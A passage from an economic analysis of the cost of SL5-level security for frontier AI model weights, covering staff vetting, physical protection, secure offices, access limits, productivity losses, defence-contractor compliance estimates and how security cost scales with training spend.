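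| Repeat of a Tier 5 investigation | $3,230 |
| Continuous vetting | $83.40 a year |

The government's investigation tiers are separate from the five tiers in the SL5 draft. Continuous vetting means automated checks of official records, with follow-up when a check raises an alert. The Department of Defense pays $6,240 for a Tier 5 investigation because its price includes adjudication, the decision on whether the findings are acceptable.

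At these prices, a basic check every 18 months plus continuous vetting costs about $215 per employee a year. For someone with sensitive access, two repeat Tier 5 investigations a year plus continuous vetting would cost about $6,500. This is a demanding reading of the "extensive" screening RAND recommends every six months, because RAND doesn't define the term. The government is moving away from repeat investigations, and DCSA expects nearly all its customers to use continuous vetting. If continuous vetting alone were enough for the six-monthly screening, the cost would be under $100 a year.

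The list prices may not cover the full cost of the work. According to a DCSA notice reproduced on the US National Institutes of Health staff page *For Administrators*, the agency held or cut its rates for six years to run down its cash reserves. It then raised investigation prices by 10% for the 2026 financial year, as a first step towards full-cost pricing. DCSA had expected to need another 10% increase for 2027, but says more efficient processes let it avoid this.

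A private developer probably can't buy these services directly, because DCSA requires an interagency agreement, a contract between government bodies. It could pay a private firm to do the interviews. DCSA's separate prices are a rough guide to the cost: $1,139 for an in-depth interview with the employee, $424 for each interview with someone who knows them, and $275 for each record search in the field. At those prices, one employee interview, six interviews with others and five searches would cost $5,058, not far below the price of a Tier 5 investigation.

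Government records are harder to replace. DCSA charges $24 to check the FBI's investigation files and $10 for a check with the US financial crimes agency. These checks are among the cheapest items on the list, but a private firm can't simply order them. Thiergart and colleagues limit their disclosure process to sources a company may lawfully use. They suggest developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new laws to vet staff well enough. Government vetting has also failed at times. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade.

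Waiting for the results can cost much more than the investigation. If a researcher who costs $1 million a year waits three months to start useful work, the developer loses $250,000, about 42 times the price of a Tier 5 investigation. DCSA's priority service costs only 8% more than the standard one. Provisional access during vetting would reduce the loss, and the SL5 draft allows it if the developer adds other safeguards.

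Some candidates may also refuse a job that requires them to report their foreign contacts and restricts what they do after they leave. If a developer had to pay 10% more for 170 employees who each cost $1 million a year, it would spend an extra $17 million a year, compared with $1.1 million for screening them.

### Monitoring and bodyguards

Much of the basic monitoring is software that the developer needs anyway, but people have to interpret the results. For example, if one analyst at $400,000 a year monitors 50 people with sensitive access, the cost is $8,000 per person a year. If the developer's security team already includes these analysts, adding this cost would count them twice.

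RAND's SL5 list includes protection for employees outside work. It recommends physical protection, such as security guards, and counterintelligence support for all senior officials and everyone with access to sensitive materials. These measures are meant to make these people harder to threaten or extort.

The cost depends on how much protection each employee gets. Round-the-clock protection for one person would take five guards and cost $750,000 a year, or about $128 million a year for 170 people. Giving all 170 only home alarms, advice and occasional help, at an assumed $20,000 each, would cost $3.4 million. A developer seems more likely to guard a few senior people and give the rest the cheaper package.

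### A desk in a secure office

Researchers can use the SL5 network only from a Red Zone, so each needs a secure desk. The extra construction cost comes from the US Army Corps of Engineers' pricing method, assuming 150 square feet per person. The table spreads this cost over 15 years without interest and uses the illustrative $6.4 million a year for each site's guards, vetted staff and one-off costs.

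| People in the office | Extra construction, per person per year | Site costs, per person per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $12,000 | $213,000 | $225,000 |
| 150 | $9,000 | $43,000 | $52,000 |
| 600 | $7,300 | $10,700 | $18,000 |

In the smallest office, guards and vetted staff cost far more than the walls. A small developer could reduce the cost by putting its researchers in the same secure building as its computers, if the researchers were willing to move. An office that closes at night and locks its material away might also need fewer guards. A large developer can lose its cost advantage if it spreads its researchers across several cities. Splitting 600 people among four offices of 150 would raise the yearly cost from about $11 million to $31 million.

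Desk sharing would lower the cost per employee if researchers needed the SL5 network for only part of the week, since two people could use one desk on different days. It would save less for a developer whose research ideas also need protection, because ordinary discussions would have to take place in secure rooms too.

### What a limit on access does to the bill

RAND's SL3 limits allow 100 people to run their own code on the weights, 50 to work with the weights directly and 20 to copy them. That is at most 170 people, and probably fewer because the groups are likely to overlap. Customers and employees who only send the model questions don't count towards the limits.

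Because the limits are fixed, any cost that follows access to the weights stops growing once a developer reaches them. The staff part of the security bill can be written as

bH + wR + a × min(W, L).

H is the number of employees, and b is the yearly cost of basic checks on each. R is the number of people who use the SL5 network, and w is the cost of a secure desk. W is the number of people who would have access to the weights if there were no limit on that number, L is the limit, and a is the extra cost per person with access. min(W, L) is the smaller of W and L.

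In the following example, 30% of employees need secure desks and 20% would have access to the weights if there were no limit. Screening, monitoring and the cheaper kind of personal protection cost $34,500 for each person with access. Secure desks cost $18,000 each.

| Yearly cost | 2,000 employees | 8,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks for everyone | $0.4 million | $1.7 million |
| Secure desks | $10.8 million | $43.2 million |
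| Extra cost of access, no limit | $13.8 million | $55.2 million |
| Extra cost of access, limit of 170 | $5.9 million | $5.9 million |

With the limit, the extra cost of access is about $2,900 per employee at the smaller developer and about $730 at the larger one. The total staff cost is still three times as high at the larger developer, at $51 million compared with $17 million, mostly because of the desks.

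Lost productivity may offset part of the saving. Limiting direct access to 170 people covers 8.5% of staff at the smaller developer but only about 2% at the larger one, so more researchers at the larger developer must work without direct access they could have used.

### How few people should have access?

RAND's experts disagreed sharply over whether a developer must cut the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens. The cost of screening can't be the main issue, because going from 170 people to 30 would save only $4.8 million a year in the example above. If everyone with access needed a bodyguard, the same cut would save about $107 million a year.

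The security benefit depends on how easily an attacker can recruit people and on whether one recruit is enough. Suppose everyone with access has the same independent chance of working for an attacker in a given year. The chance that the attacker has enough people is then:

| People with access | Recruits needed | 1 in 1,000 can be recruited | 1 in 100 can be recruited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | One | 16% | 82% |
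| 30 | One | 3% | 26% |
| 170 | Two | 1.3% | 51% |
| 30 | Two | 0.04% | 3.6% |

A working two-person rule reduces the risk more than limiting access to 30 people does if recruitment is rare, but less if one person in a hundred is recruitable. That pessimistic rate is not absurd, since the 82% chance it implies is close to RAND's estimate that a top state has a more than 80% chance of bribing or persuading someone at a typical company.

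Recruitment isn't independent in practice, because a state could choose two people who regularly approve each other's work, or recruit one and deceive the other. The two-person rule may therefore help less than the table suggests. Limiting all sensitive work to a few dozen people also has weaknesses, because they are easier to identify and follow, and they may approve requests carelessly when overloaded.

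### The cost of lost time

Several measures take up researchers' time. RAND expects SL3's security reviews of sensitive actions may cause significant delays, and employees have to renew their access permissions periodically. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, and employees generally have to leave their phones outside. At SL5, the network has no outside connection, so researchers can't look things up online at the same desk.

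A researcher who waits a day for approval loses less than a day's work if they have something else to do. If they make two requests a week and lose an hour on each, mostly from switching between tasks, that is 5% of a 40-hour week. Getting in and out of the secure area could take another 20 minutes a day (4%), and using a separate computer for outside information another 30 minutes (6%). Together, these would take about 15% of the researcher's time. If each request held up half a day's work instead of an hour's, approvals alone would take 20%.

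These working patterns are invented, and RAND's experts differed widely in their estimates of what such measures would cost. The table therefore uses a range of productivity losses for 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each. The last column adds $5 billion a year of computing and assumes that the developer loses the same percentage of its value.

| Time lost | Extra researchers needed to make it up | Lost pay | Lost pay and computing |
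|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53 | $50 million | $300 million |
| 10% | 111 | $100 million | $600 million |
| 20% | 250 | $200 million | $1.2 billion |

The last column is probably too high for a developer with a long queue of experiments, because the chips can keep running while people wait. Even without that column, a 2% loss would cost $20 million a year, more than the $18 million for 1,000 secure desks in offices of 600.

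Less collaboration could do more lasting damage because new methods build on old ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If security slowed a developer's progress on methods by 10%, each halving would take 8.9 months. To get the same result, the developer would need 11% more computing after one year than without the slowdown, and 23% more after two years. The more the developer can use methods published by others, the smaller the loss would be.

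The damage would be greatest if the developer also protected its research ideas from the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' upper-level measures include restricting researchers' travel and communication, and dividing knowledge so that fewer people understand a whole project. A researcher may then repeat an experiment that failed in another group, or never hear about a useful result.

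### Can better software avoid most of the loss?

Thiergart has called the productivity losses from extreme compartmentalisation "prohibitive". On the narrower worry about access, RAND says a developer can give researchers software that lets them use the weights but not copy them. It believes this could significantly reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

RAND suggests supporting reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning with two functions. One runs numerical inputs through the model and returns the results of its final layer. The other takes a measure of how those results should change and calculates how the inputs would have to change. With both, a researcher could train a small component attached to the model without reading the model's weights.

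Restricted software works less well for research that examines the weights themselves. RAND would allow complete freedom on an isolated network but considers that option more expensive and harder to scale. Suppose 850 of the 1,000 researchers can use restricted software and lose 3% of their time, while the other 150 need the isolated network and lose 20%. The average loss is then about 5.6%, or $56 million in pay, compared with $200 million if all 1,000 lost 20%.

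RAND's reply is strong at SL3, where most researchers can keep their normal offices and internet connections. It is weaker at SL5, because restricted software doesn't remove the security doors or connect the network to the outside. If the doors and the isolated network took 10% of the 850 researchers' time, the average loss would rise to 11.5%. The software also wouldn't restore conversations between researchers who aren't allowed to discuss their work.

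To limit the lost time, the SL5 draft allows rapid prototyping outside the weight enclaves. It also expects AI models to design and run many of the experiments there. These models would not have to wait at security doors, so less time would be lost as they took over more of the research. The people who review their work could then become the bottleneck, and a one-hour delay in an approval might hold up far more work than it does today.

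## What do existing security rules show about cost and firm size?

Most prices for protecting AI weights are assumptions, but the US government has published cost estimates for another set of security rules, with separate figures for small and larger firms. These estimates only partly support the idea that larger firms pay proportionally less. Proving compliance costs nearly the same for a firm of any size. The protections against advanced attackers cost a larger firm about eight times as much as a small one, which is proportionally less only if the larger firm is more than eight times as big. A separate study finds that the share of wages that US firms spend on compliance staff rises until a firm has about 500 employees, then falls slightly.

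### The official estimate for defence contractors

The US military shares sensitive but unclassified information with its contractors and wants proof that they protect it. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sets three levels of requirements. Level 1 requires 15 basic safeguards. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and the contract determines whether a firm may assess itself or must hire an accredited assessor. Level 3 adds protection against advanced persistent threats, meaning attackers with the skill and resources to combine hacking, physical access and deception. Few contractors need Level 3, but it is the closest to what an AI developer would need against state attackers.

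The department estimated average costs for small and larger firms, using official definitions of "small" that vary by industry. The ratios in the last column are calculated from its figures.

| Cost per firm | Small firm | Larger firm | Larger ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 self-assessment, every three years | $34,277 | $43,403 | 1.3 |
| Level 2 outside certification, every three years | $101,752 | $112,345 | 1.1 |
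| Level 2 confirmation, in each year between | $1,459 | $2,712 | 1.9 |
| Level 3 assessment, every three years | $9,050 | $39,021 | 4.3 |
| Level 3 confirmation, in each year between | $1,876 | $2,712 | 1.4 |
| Level 3 protections, one-off | $2.7 million | $21.1 million | 7.8 |
| Level 3 protections, every year | $490,000 | $4.12 million | 8.4 |

The table has no row for Level 2 protections because contractors have been required to have them since the end of 2017, so the department treated that money as already spent. The Level 3 protections were new, and the cost listed for them covers only what Level 3 adds to Level 2. Government assessors carry out the Level 3 assessment free of charge, so the assessment figures are for the firm's own time.

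The costs in the Level 2 rows are almost the same whatever a firm's size, but they cover only assessment, which is a tiny part of the total at Level 3. Over the first three years, the assessments for both levels make up 2.7% of what a small firm spends to reach and keep Level 3, and 0.5% of what a larger firm spends.

The department refuses to relax the requirements for small firms because, it says, protecting one document takes the same measures as protecting many. The cost of those measures is not fixed, however, because the amount of equipment and work they involve varies with firm size. The department's cost estimate is about eight times higher for a larger firm, probably because it assumes that larger firms have bigger and more complex networks.

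### Why small firms pay more per hour

In a Level 2 certification, the outside assessor costs a small firm $31,234 for 120 hours and a larger firm $52,056 for 200 hours. The rest of the cost is the firm's own work, such as gathering evidence and answering questions. This work costs the small firm more, $70,518 compared with $60,289, even though it takes the small firm less than half as many hours.

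The Department of Defense estimates that the annual Level 1 self-assessment costs a small firm $5,977 and a larger one $4,042, although both need about the same number of hours. The difference comes from the hourly rates. The department assumes that larger firms have full-time cybersecurity staff, and prices their IT specialists at $36 to $97 an hour. It assumes that small firms have no such staff and hire consultants at $260 an hour.

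AI developers aiming for SL4 or SL5 would not differ in this way, because RAND expects even the smallest of them to have about 100 security staff. A small developer would have its own specialists to prepare for an assessment, but would have to pay them all year. The CMMC assessment figures include only the hours that a larger firm's security staff spend on the assessment.

### Is eight times the cost a smaller share?

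The one-off Level 3 cost, spread over five years without interest, comes to $540,000 a year for a small firm and $4.22 million for a larger one. Adding the yearly cost of the protections brings the totals to $1.03 million and $8.34 million a year, so the larger firm pays 8.1 times as much. Spreading the one-off cost over a different period would barely change this ratio, because the one-off and yearly costs are each about eight times as high for the larger firm.

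The estimates do not include headcounts, so calculating a cost per employee requires an assumption. Suppose the small firm has 100 employees and therefore pays $10,300 for each. The table shows how the comparison changes with the size of the larger firm. The last column is based on a straight line fitted to the two totals, with a fixed cost plus a constant cost per employee, as in the cost function for AI developers.

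| Employees at the larger firm | Its yearly cost per employee | Compared with the small firm | Implied fixed cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $16,700 | 62% more | None |
| 1,000 | $8,300 | 19% less | $0.2 million |
| 5,000 | $1,700 | 84% less | $0.9 million |

The two firms pay the same per employee if the larger one has about 810 employees. If the larger firm has fewer, cost rises faster than headcount. If it has 5,000, the fixed cost is about 86% of the small firm's total cost, but only 11% of the larger firm's.

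The group of larger contractors includes companies as big as Boeing, so its average headcount is probably well above 810. Some economies of scale at Level 3 therefore seem likely, but their strength is unknown. The department also gives one average for all larger firms, so its figures cannot show whether costs keep falling as a firm grows from 1,000 employees to 10,000, the range that matters most for frontier AI developers.

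Headcount may also be the wrong measure of firm size. A contractor can seek certification for its whole network or only for an enclave, a separate part of the network where it keeps the sensitive information. If it certifies only an enclave, the cost depends on the enclave's size, so a huge company with a small enclave could pay less than a medium-sized company that puts everything on one network. For an AI developer with few employees and many chips, headcount would understate the cost.

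### How the estimates compare with real spending

The Level 3 figures come from officials who price contracts and assess contractors, not from invoices. Contractors had complained that the estimates for an earlier version of the programme were too low, so the Department of Defense allowed for more preparation time and the use of consultants in its new estimates. After further complaints, it left the new estimates unchanged.

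The US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026), a government agency that supports small firms, estimates much higher total compliance costs for a small firm, up to about $593,800 with an outside assessment or $388,600 with a self-assessment. If the first figure covers the same Level 2 certification that the Department of Defense prices at $101,752, more than 80% of the total is for something other than the assessment, presumably the protections that the department left out. The SBA's figures are upper estimates from an agency that wanted the rules eased. There are no equivalent figures for larger firms, so the estimates can't show whether Level 2 protections cost larger firms proportionally less.

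The SBA's two totals differ by about $205,000, three times the gap between the department's estimates for an outside certification and a self-assessment. A shortage of assessors could partly explain the larger gap. The SBA counts only about 100 approved assessors for the more than 120,000 small businesses that would have needed to comply. If a shortage doubled the assessor's hourly rate, a small firm would pay $31,234 more and a larger one $52,056 more, a heavier burden for the small firm relative to its size.

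Actual prices may take a while to appear, because the phase that would have made outside certification much more common is on hold. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reports that the department has suspended this phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, while a task force reviews the programme. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes Redspin's third annual survey of defence contractors, in which most respondents either had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one, and spending on cybersecurity was largely unchanged. These findings are evidence of how spending responded to the suspension, but not of how it varies with firm size.

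The department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently put the required protections in place, and that some postponed the work for years under plans with no end date. A survey of such firms, even one based on real invoices, could therefore far understate what the protections cost.

### Compliance staff in 1.2 million workplaces

The best evidence on actual spending by firm size concerns government regulation in general. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates what share of a firm's wages pays for complying with rules. It combines a US government survey of the occupations at about 1.2 million workplaces, covering 2002 to 2014, with ratings of how closely each of 19,636 job tasks relates to regulation. The average firm spends between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wages on compliance, depending on how broadly one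 defines a regulatory task.

The share rises with firm size and then falls. It is about 47% higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms, and about 18% higher than at the largest. Trebbi and Zhang give the same percentages in the published version of the study. These percentages imply that the largest firms spend a share about 25% higher than the smallest do (1.47/1.18). If the costs were simply fixed, the largest firms would spend a smaller share than the smallest. If average pay were the same at every firm size, cost per employee would follow the same curve as the share.

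The pattern also appears when the researchers compare firms within an industry or state, and when they follow the same firm over time. A sample of 14 million job advertisements is consistent with this pattern, since medium-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation.

Trebbi and colleagues looked at three possible causes. The first is fixed costs. Large firms give the work to specialists, which is cheaper than having many employees each do a little of it. The second is that US rules exempt small firms from many requirements, and the third is uneven enforcement. To tell the last two apart, the researchers used the fact that a change in one agency's rules or inspections affects some firms much more than others. They found that exemptions help explain the rise up to 500 employees, and found no evidence that enforcement plays a part.

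The rise should not carry over to AI developers who all need SL5, because attackers don't exempt small targets. The fall might carry over, but the share drops by only about 15% from 500 employees to the largest firms. Regulation in general also includes many duties that grow with every employee, such as payroll and workplace safety rules, whereas much of the work at SL5 depends on the attacker or the equipment.

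The study leaves out three kinds of cost that matter for SL5: one-off set-up costs, structures such as reinforced walls, and services that firms buy from outside. Omitting set-up costs probably understates the advantage of size, because a large firm can spread them further. Trebbi and colleagues consider the omission of outside services minor, citing industry surveys in which outside advisers accounted for 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. The share is much higher in the Defense Department's estimates for a Level 2 certification, where consultants and assessors receive about 76% of what a small firm pays and 46% of what a larger one pays. A study of security certification that counted only employees' wages would therefore greatly understate small firms' costs.

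### Why firms spend less than they should

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared US security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards, and conducted 17 interviews. They do not calculate a cost per firm. Like Nevo, they argue that competition leads firms to underinvest in security. What firms spend can therefore be a poor guide to what they need to spend.

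Voluntary rules may not change this much. The US electricity industry had voluntary security and reliability standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. The industry's standards body asked for legal powers and received them in 2005. Legal powers help only if the regulator has enough staff to use them. In health care, the number of federal investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while data breaches rose sharply. A hospital that doubts anyone will check can spend less on security than the rules require.

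Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict standards could favour well-resourced AI companies and keep smaller ones out of the market, but they did not measure this effect. If this happened, the cost to small firms would also be harder to measure, because those that found compliance too expensive would have left before any survey. The SBA reports that the burden of CMMC led many small contractors to leave defence work or consider leaving.

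One remedy is to match requirements to a firm's risk and its capacity to meet them. For AI, Mitch and colleagues sketch a government scheme with tiers that could depend on the amount of computing used to train a model. A developer just above a threshold would have to pay for much more protection than one just below it, so cost relative to size could jump as developers grew, much as it rises among small US firms. Lighter requirements make sense for weights that are less dangerous to lose, but basing them on a firm's capacity is harder to defend when two developers hold equally capable models, because the smaller developer's weights would then be easier to steal.

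### The cost of waiting for approval

A cloud service that handles classified government work has some of the same problems as an SL5 developer, since both must run expensive computers for outside users while defending those computers against foreign states. But there seems to be no official public figure for what a provider pays to have such a service authorised, or for how that cost varies with the provider's size.

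The available evidence is about delays in FedRAMP, the programme that authorises ordinary cloud services for US government agencies. Mitch and colleagues report that FedRAMP has struggled to keep up with applicants, and that some agencies have used unauthorised services instead of waiting. Preparing an application is probably close to a fixed cost for each service, but the cost of waiting grows with the sales it delays. For example, a one-year delay would cost $10 million in revenue for a provider expecting $10 million of government business a year, and $1 billion for one expecting $1 billion. Both would lose the same share of expected sales, though a small provider may run out of money first.

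### Which results apply to AI developers

The comparisons differ in whether firms of every size need the same protection, whether anyone observed the costs, and which attacker the protection is meant to stop. The last column gives a judgement based on those differences.

| Evidence | Same protection at every size? | Estimated or observed? | Attacker | What applies to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
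| CMMC Level 2 assessments | Yes | Estimated | A range of threats | Outside audits cost little more for a larger firm |
| CMMC Level 3 protections | Yes | Estimated | Advanced attackers | Protections cost more for larger firms, perhaps less than in proportion |
| SBA's totals for small firms | Yes | Estimated | A range of threats | Assessment fees are a small part of the total |
| Trebbi and colleagues | No, many small firms are exempt | Observed, for staff | None in particular | Specialist teams give large firms a modest saving |
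| Mitch and colleagues | Varies by industry | Case studies and interviews | Varies by industry | Firms may spend less than protection costs |

None of these firms is defending against anything like SL5's attacker. Level 3 comes closest, but it protects unclassified information, and a state would be unlikely to spend $1 billion and assign 1,000 people to steal that from one contractor. Maintaining Level 3 also costs a larger contractor only $4.12 million a year, about 8% of the $52 million a year that a 100-person SL4 security team would cost at the salaries assumed earlier.

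Fixed costs probably matter more against a stronger attacker. But SL5 also adds costs that grow with computing power, such as tamper protection and lost speed, which neither CMMC nor the regulation study measures. If these costs are large, an AI developer would save less by growing than the contractor figures suggest.

Defence contractors have one way to avoid the fixed costs. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) confirms that a subcontractor needs no CMMC assessment of its own if it handles the protected information only on the main contractor's systems. A small AI developer could similarly train its models inside a larger company's secure facility, though the companies most likely to own one may also be its competitors.

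## Does security cost per dollar of training spend fall as developers grow?

With round figures for each kind of cost, a developer that spends $200 million a year on training pays 62 cents for security per dollar of that spending. One that spends ten times as much pays 12.5 cents, and one that spends a hundred times as much pays 8 cents. The cost per dollar falls, but nearly all of the drop comes with the first tenfold increase in spending. The remaining drop is small enough that a worse slowdown, or a training run split awkwardly between sites, could cancel it.

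### Three developers

The small developer in this model spends $200 million a year on training and has 200 employees and one secure site. The medium developer spends $2 billion a year and has 2,000 employees and one site. The large developer spends $20 billion a year and has 8,000 employees and four sites. All the prices are assumptions. Each developer needs a security team of 100 people or 5% of its staff, whichever is larger, at $600,000 per person. Each site costs $50 million a year. Vetting, monitoring and secure desks cost $20,000 per employee, and encryption and security checks use up 5% of the computing.

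| Yearly cost (share of training spend) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | $60 million (30%) | $60 million (3%) | $240 million (1.2%) |
| Secure sites | $50 million (25%) | $50 million (2.5%) | $200 million (1%) |
| Vetting, monitoring and desks | $4 million (2%) | $40 million (2%) | $160 million (0.8%) |
| Lost speed | $10 million (5%) | $100 million (5%) | $1 billion (5%) |
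| Total | $124 million (62%) | $250 million (12.5%) | $1.6 billion (8%) |

The small and medium developers pay the same amount for the team and the site. Those two items equal 55% of the small developer's training spend and 5.5% of the medium one's, which accounts for the whole difference in their security cost per dollar of training spend.

The large developer has four times the medium one's staff and sites but ten times its training spend, so the costs in the first three rows each fall by 60% as a share of training spend. Those costs total 7.5% at the medium developer, so the saving is only 4.5 percentage points. Lost speed makes up 8% of the small developer's security cost and more than 60% of the large one's. If the large developer kept growing, opened one site for every $5 billion of training spend and added staff much more slowly than it added spending, its security cost would approach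 6% of training spend, with 5% from lost speed and 1% from sites. It could get closer to 5% only by fitting more computing into each site.

A developer at SL3 already pays part of the cost of SL5. Under RAND's staffing figures, the medium and large developers would already have enough security staff for SL5, while the small one would have to grow its staff from 24 to 100. Excluding the cost of existing staff, moving up to SL5 would cost about 55% of training spend for the small developer, 9.5% for the medium one and 6.8% for the large one.

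### Replacing the round numbers

Published figures can replace some of these assumptions: RAND's benchmarks for team size, US military building costs for the secure construction premium, and US government prices for screening. The rest of the calculation relies on assumptions from earlier examples, including that each megawatt supports $10 million of computing a year. At that rate, the three developers need 20, 200 and 2,000 megawatts.

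| Yearly cost, $ million | Small | Medium | Large | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | 52 | 52 | 172 | Published size, assumed pay |
| Data-centre sites | 11 | 49 | 456 | Official building costs, assumed floor area and guards |
| Screening, desks and personal protection | 8 | 17 | 51 | Official screening and building costs, assumed number of people and level of protection |
| Trusted software and the search for flaws | 60 | 60 | 60 | Assumed |
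| Protecting and inspecting chips | 6 | 64 | 640 | Assumed, 3.2% of computing |
| Lost speed | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Assumed, 5% of computing |
| Total | 147 | 342 | 2,379 | |
| Share of training spend | 74% | 17% | 12% | |

The flat figure of $50 million per site was too high for the small developer and far too low for the large one, because most of the extra building cost rises with floor area. Construction, chip protection and lost speed together add about 10 cents to every dollar of training spend, so security costs can't fall below roughly 10% of that spend, however large the developer grows.

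Lost speed accounts for 42% of the large developer's bill, so a good benchmark of encrypted training would change the result much more than more accurate prices for walls and guards. The simpler model gives the same pattern, so the tests below use it except where the detailed model gives a different answer.

### What real developers spend

The three sizes roughly match real companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) takes its figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their share-listing documents. Estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic rely on press reports and, since October 2026, on Anthropic's prospectus. The last column compares each developer's spending with $110 million a year, the model's price for a team of 100 and one site.

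| Developer and period | Computing for training and research | $110 million as a share of the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 78% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 51% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 2.7% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 2.2% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (projected) | About $9 billion | 1.2% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | 0.9% |

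The figures for the Chinese companies may be too low. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, attributes almost the same amount, $142 million, to MiniMax for only nine months of 2025, and $183 million to Z.ai for six. Those amounts work out to about $190 million and $370 million a year.

Epoch AI's $4.1 billion for Anthropic comes from reporting by The Information, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative. As a rough check, adding Epoch AI's $2.7 billion for serving customers gives $6.8 billion, close to the $7.3 billion total for 2025 in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. The 2026 figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It is an estimate from the prospectus and includes Anthropic's internal use of its own models.

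The fixed costs are large for a small company such as MiniMax. It spent $48 million on all its staff in those nine months, or about $64 million a year, which is close to the model's estimated cost for the security team alone. The team would cost less at Chinese salaries, but it would still be a very large addition to the payroll.

Some developers of this size don't need SL5. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a publicly released model. The small developer's 62% figure applies only if it keeps its weights secret and a state wants them enough to mount a top-priority operation.

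### Cost elasticity

Cost elasticity is the percentage by which security cost rises when training spend rises by 1%. If the elasticity is below one, security cost per dollar of training spend falls as training spend grows. For example, at an elasticity of 0.3, a 1% increase in training spend raises security cost by only 0.3%. Security cost per dollar stays the same if the elasticity is one and rises if it is above one.

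For two developers far apart in size, the average elasticity between them is

ln(S₂/S₁) ÷ ln(T₂/T₁),

where S is yearly security cost, T is yearly training spend and ln is the natural logarithm. From the small developer to the medium one, security cost roughly doubles while training spend rises tenfold, which gives 0.30. From the medium to the large developer, security cost rises 6.4 times for another tenfold increase, which gives 0.81. The detailed version gives 0.37 and 0.84.

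Each extra dollar of training costs about the same to protect as a developer grows. It adds 7 cents to the security bill between the small and medium developers, and 7.5 cents between the medium and large ones. The elasticity rises mostly because the average cost falls. At any given size, elasticity is the cost of protecting the next dollar divided by the average cost per dollar so far, and that average drops from 62 cents for the small developer to 12.5 cents for the medium one.

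Elasticity measured among small developers is therefore a poor predictor of security costs for large ones. If an elasticity of 0.30 held up to $20 billion, the large developer would pay about $504 million, less than a third of the model's $1.6 billion estimate.

### When the largest developer pays proportionally more

A slowdown that affects everyone equally makes the large developer's lead less important but can't reverse the ranking, because it adds the same number of percentage points to each ratio. The cases below change one or two assumptions at a time. In the cases that include lost time, 30% of employees are researchers who cost $1 million each.

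| Case | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 62% | 12.5% | 8% |
| No slowdown | 57% | 7.5% | 3% |
| 15% slowdown for everyone | 72% | 22.5% | 18% |
| 10% slowdown for the large developer, 5% for the others | 62% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 23 sites for the large developer | 62% | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| Researchers lose 10% of their time | 65% | 15.5% | 9.2% |
| The same, with 10% of computing also lost | 75% | 25.5% | 19.2% |
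| The same, but 20% of both lost at the large developer | 75% | 25.5% | 30.4% |

If the medium developer's slowdown stays at 5%, the large developer pays more per dollar of training spend once its own slowdown exceeds 9.5%. Heavier traffic between the large developer's chips could push its slowdown above 9.5%, unless its engineers reduce the slowdown first.

The case with 23 sites is less convincing than it looks because it depends on a flat price of $50 million for every site, even a small one. With official building costs, going from four sites to 23 with the same total floor area adds only about $120 million a year, or 0.6 percentage points.

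Splitting a training run between sites is a greater risk. Suppose the rule that keeps each weight enclave in one building makes split runs 20% less productive. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI's final training runs used 9.6% of its computing for training and research in 2024. If the slowdown affects only final runs, the large developer loses about 2% of its training spend and its ratio rises to 10%, still below the medium developer's. If it affects half of the large developer's computing, the loss is 10% and the ratio reaches 18%. The two developers have equal ratios when it affects 22.5% of the large developer's computing.

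Lost time reverses the ranking only if it is worse at the large developer, which it might be because more researchers share the same fixed limits on access and output. But the last row assumes that the chips sit idle whenever people do. If the chips kept running, security would cost the large developer 10.4% of its training spend, compared with 15.5% for the medium one.

None of these cases brings the large developer anywhere near the small one. For that, its slowdown would have to reach 59%.

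### Narrower and wider measures of size

When people quote what a model cost to train, they often mean the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of such a run from the number of calculations it needed:

cost = calculations ÷ (peak calculations per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a training run of 10²⁵ calculations takes about 11 million chip-hours on chips that peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second and work at 25% of that peak. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $22 million.

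By this method, final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's computing budget for training and research and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% of OpenAI's. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The error margins are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%.

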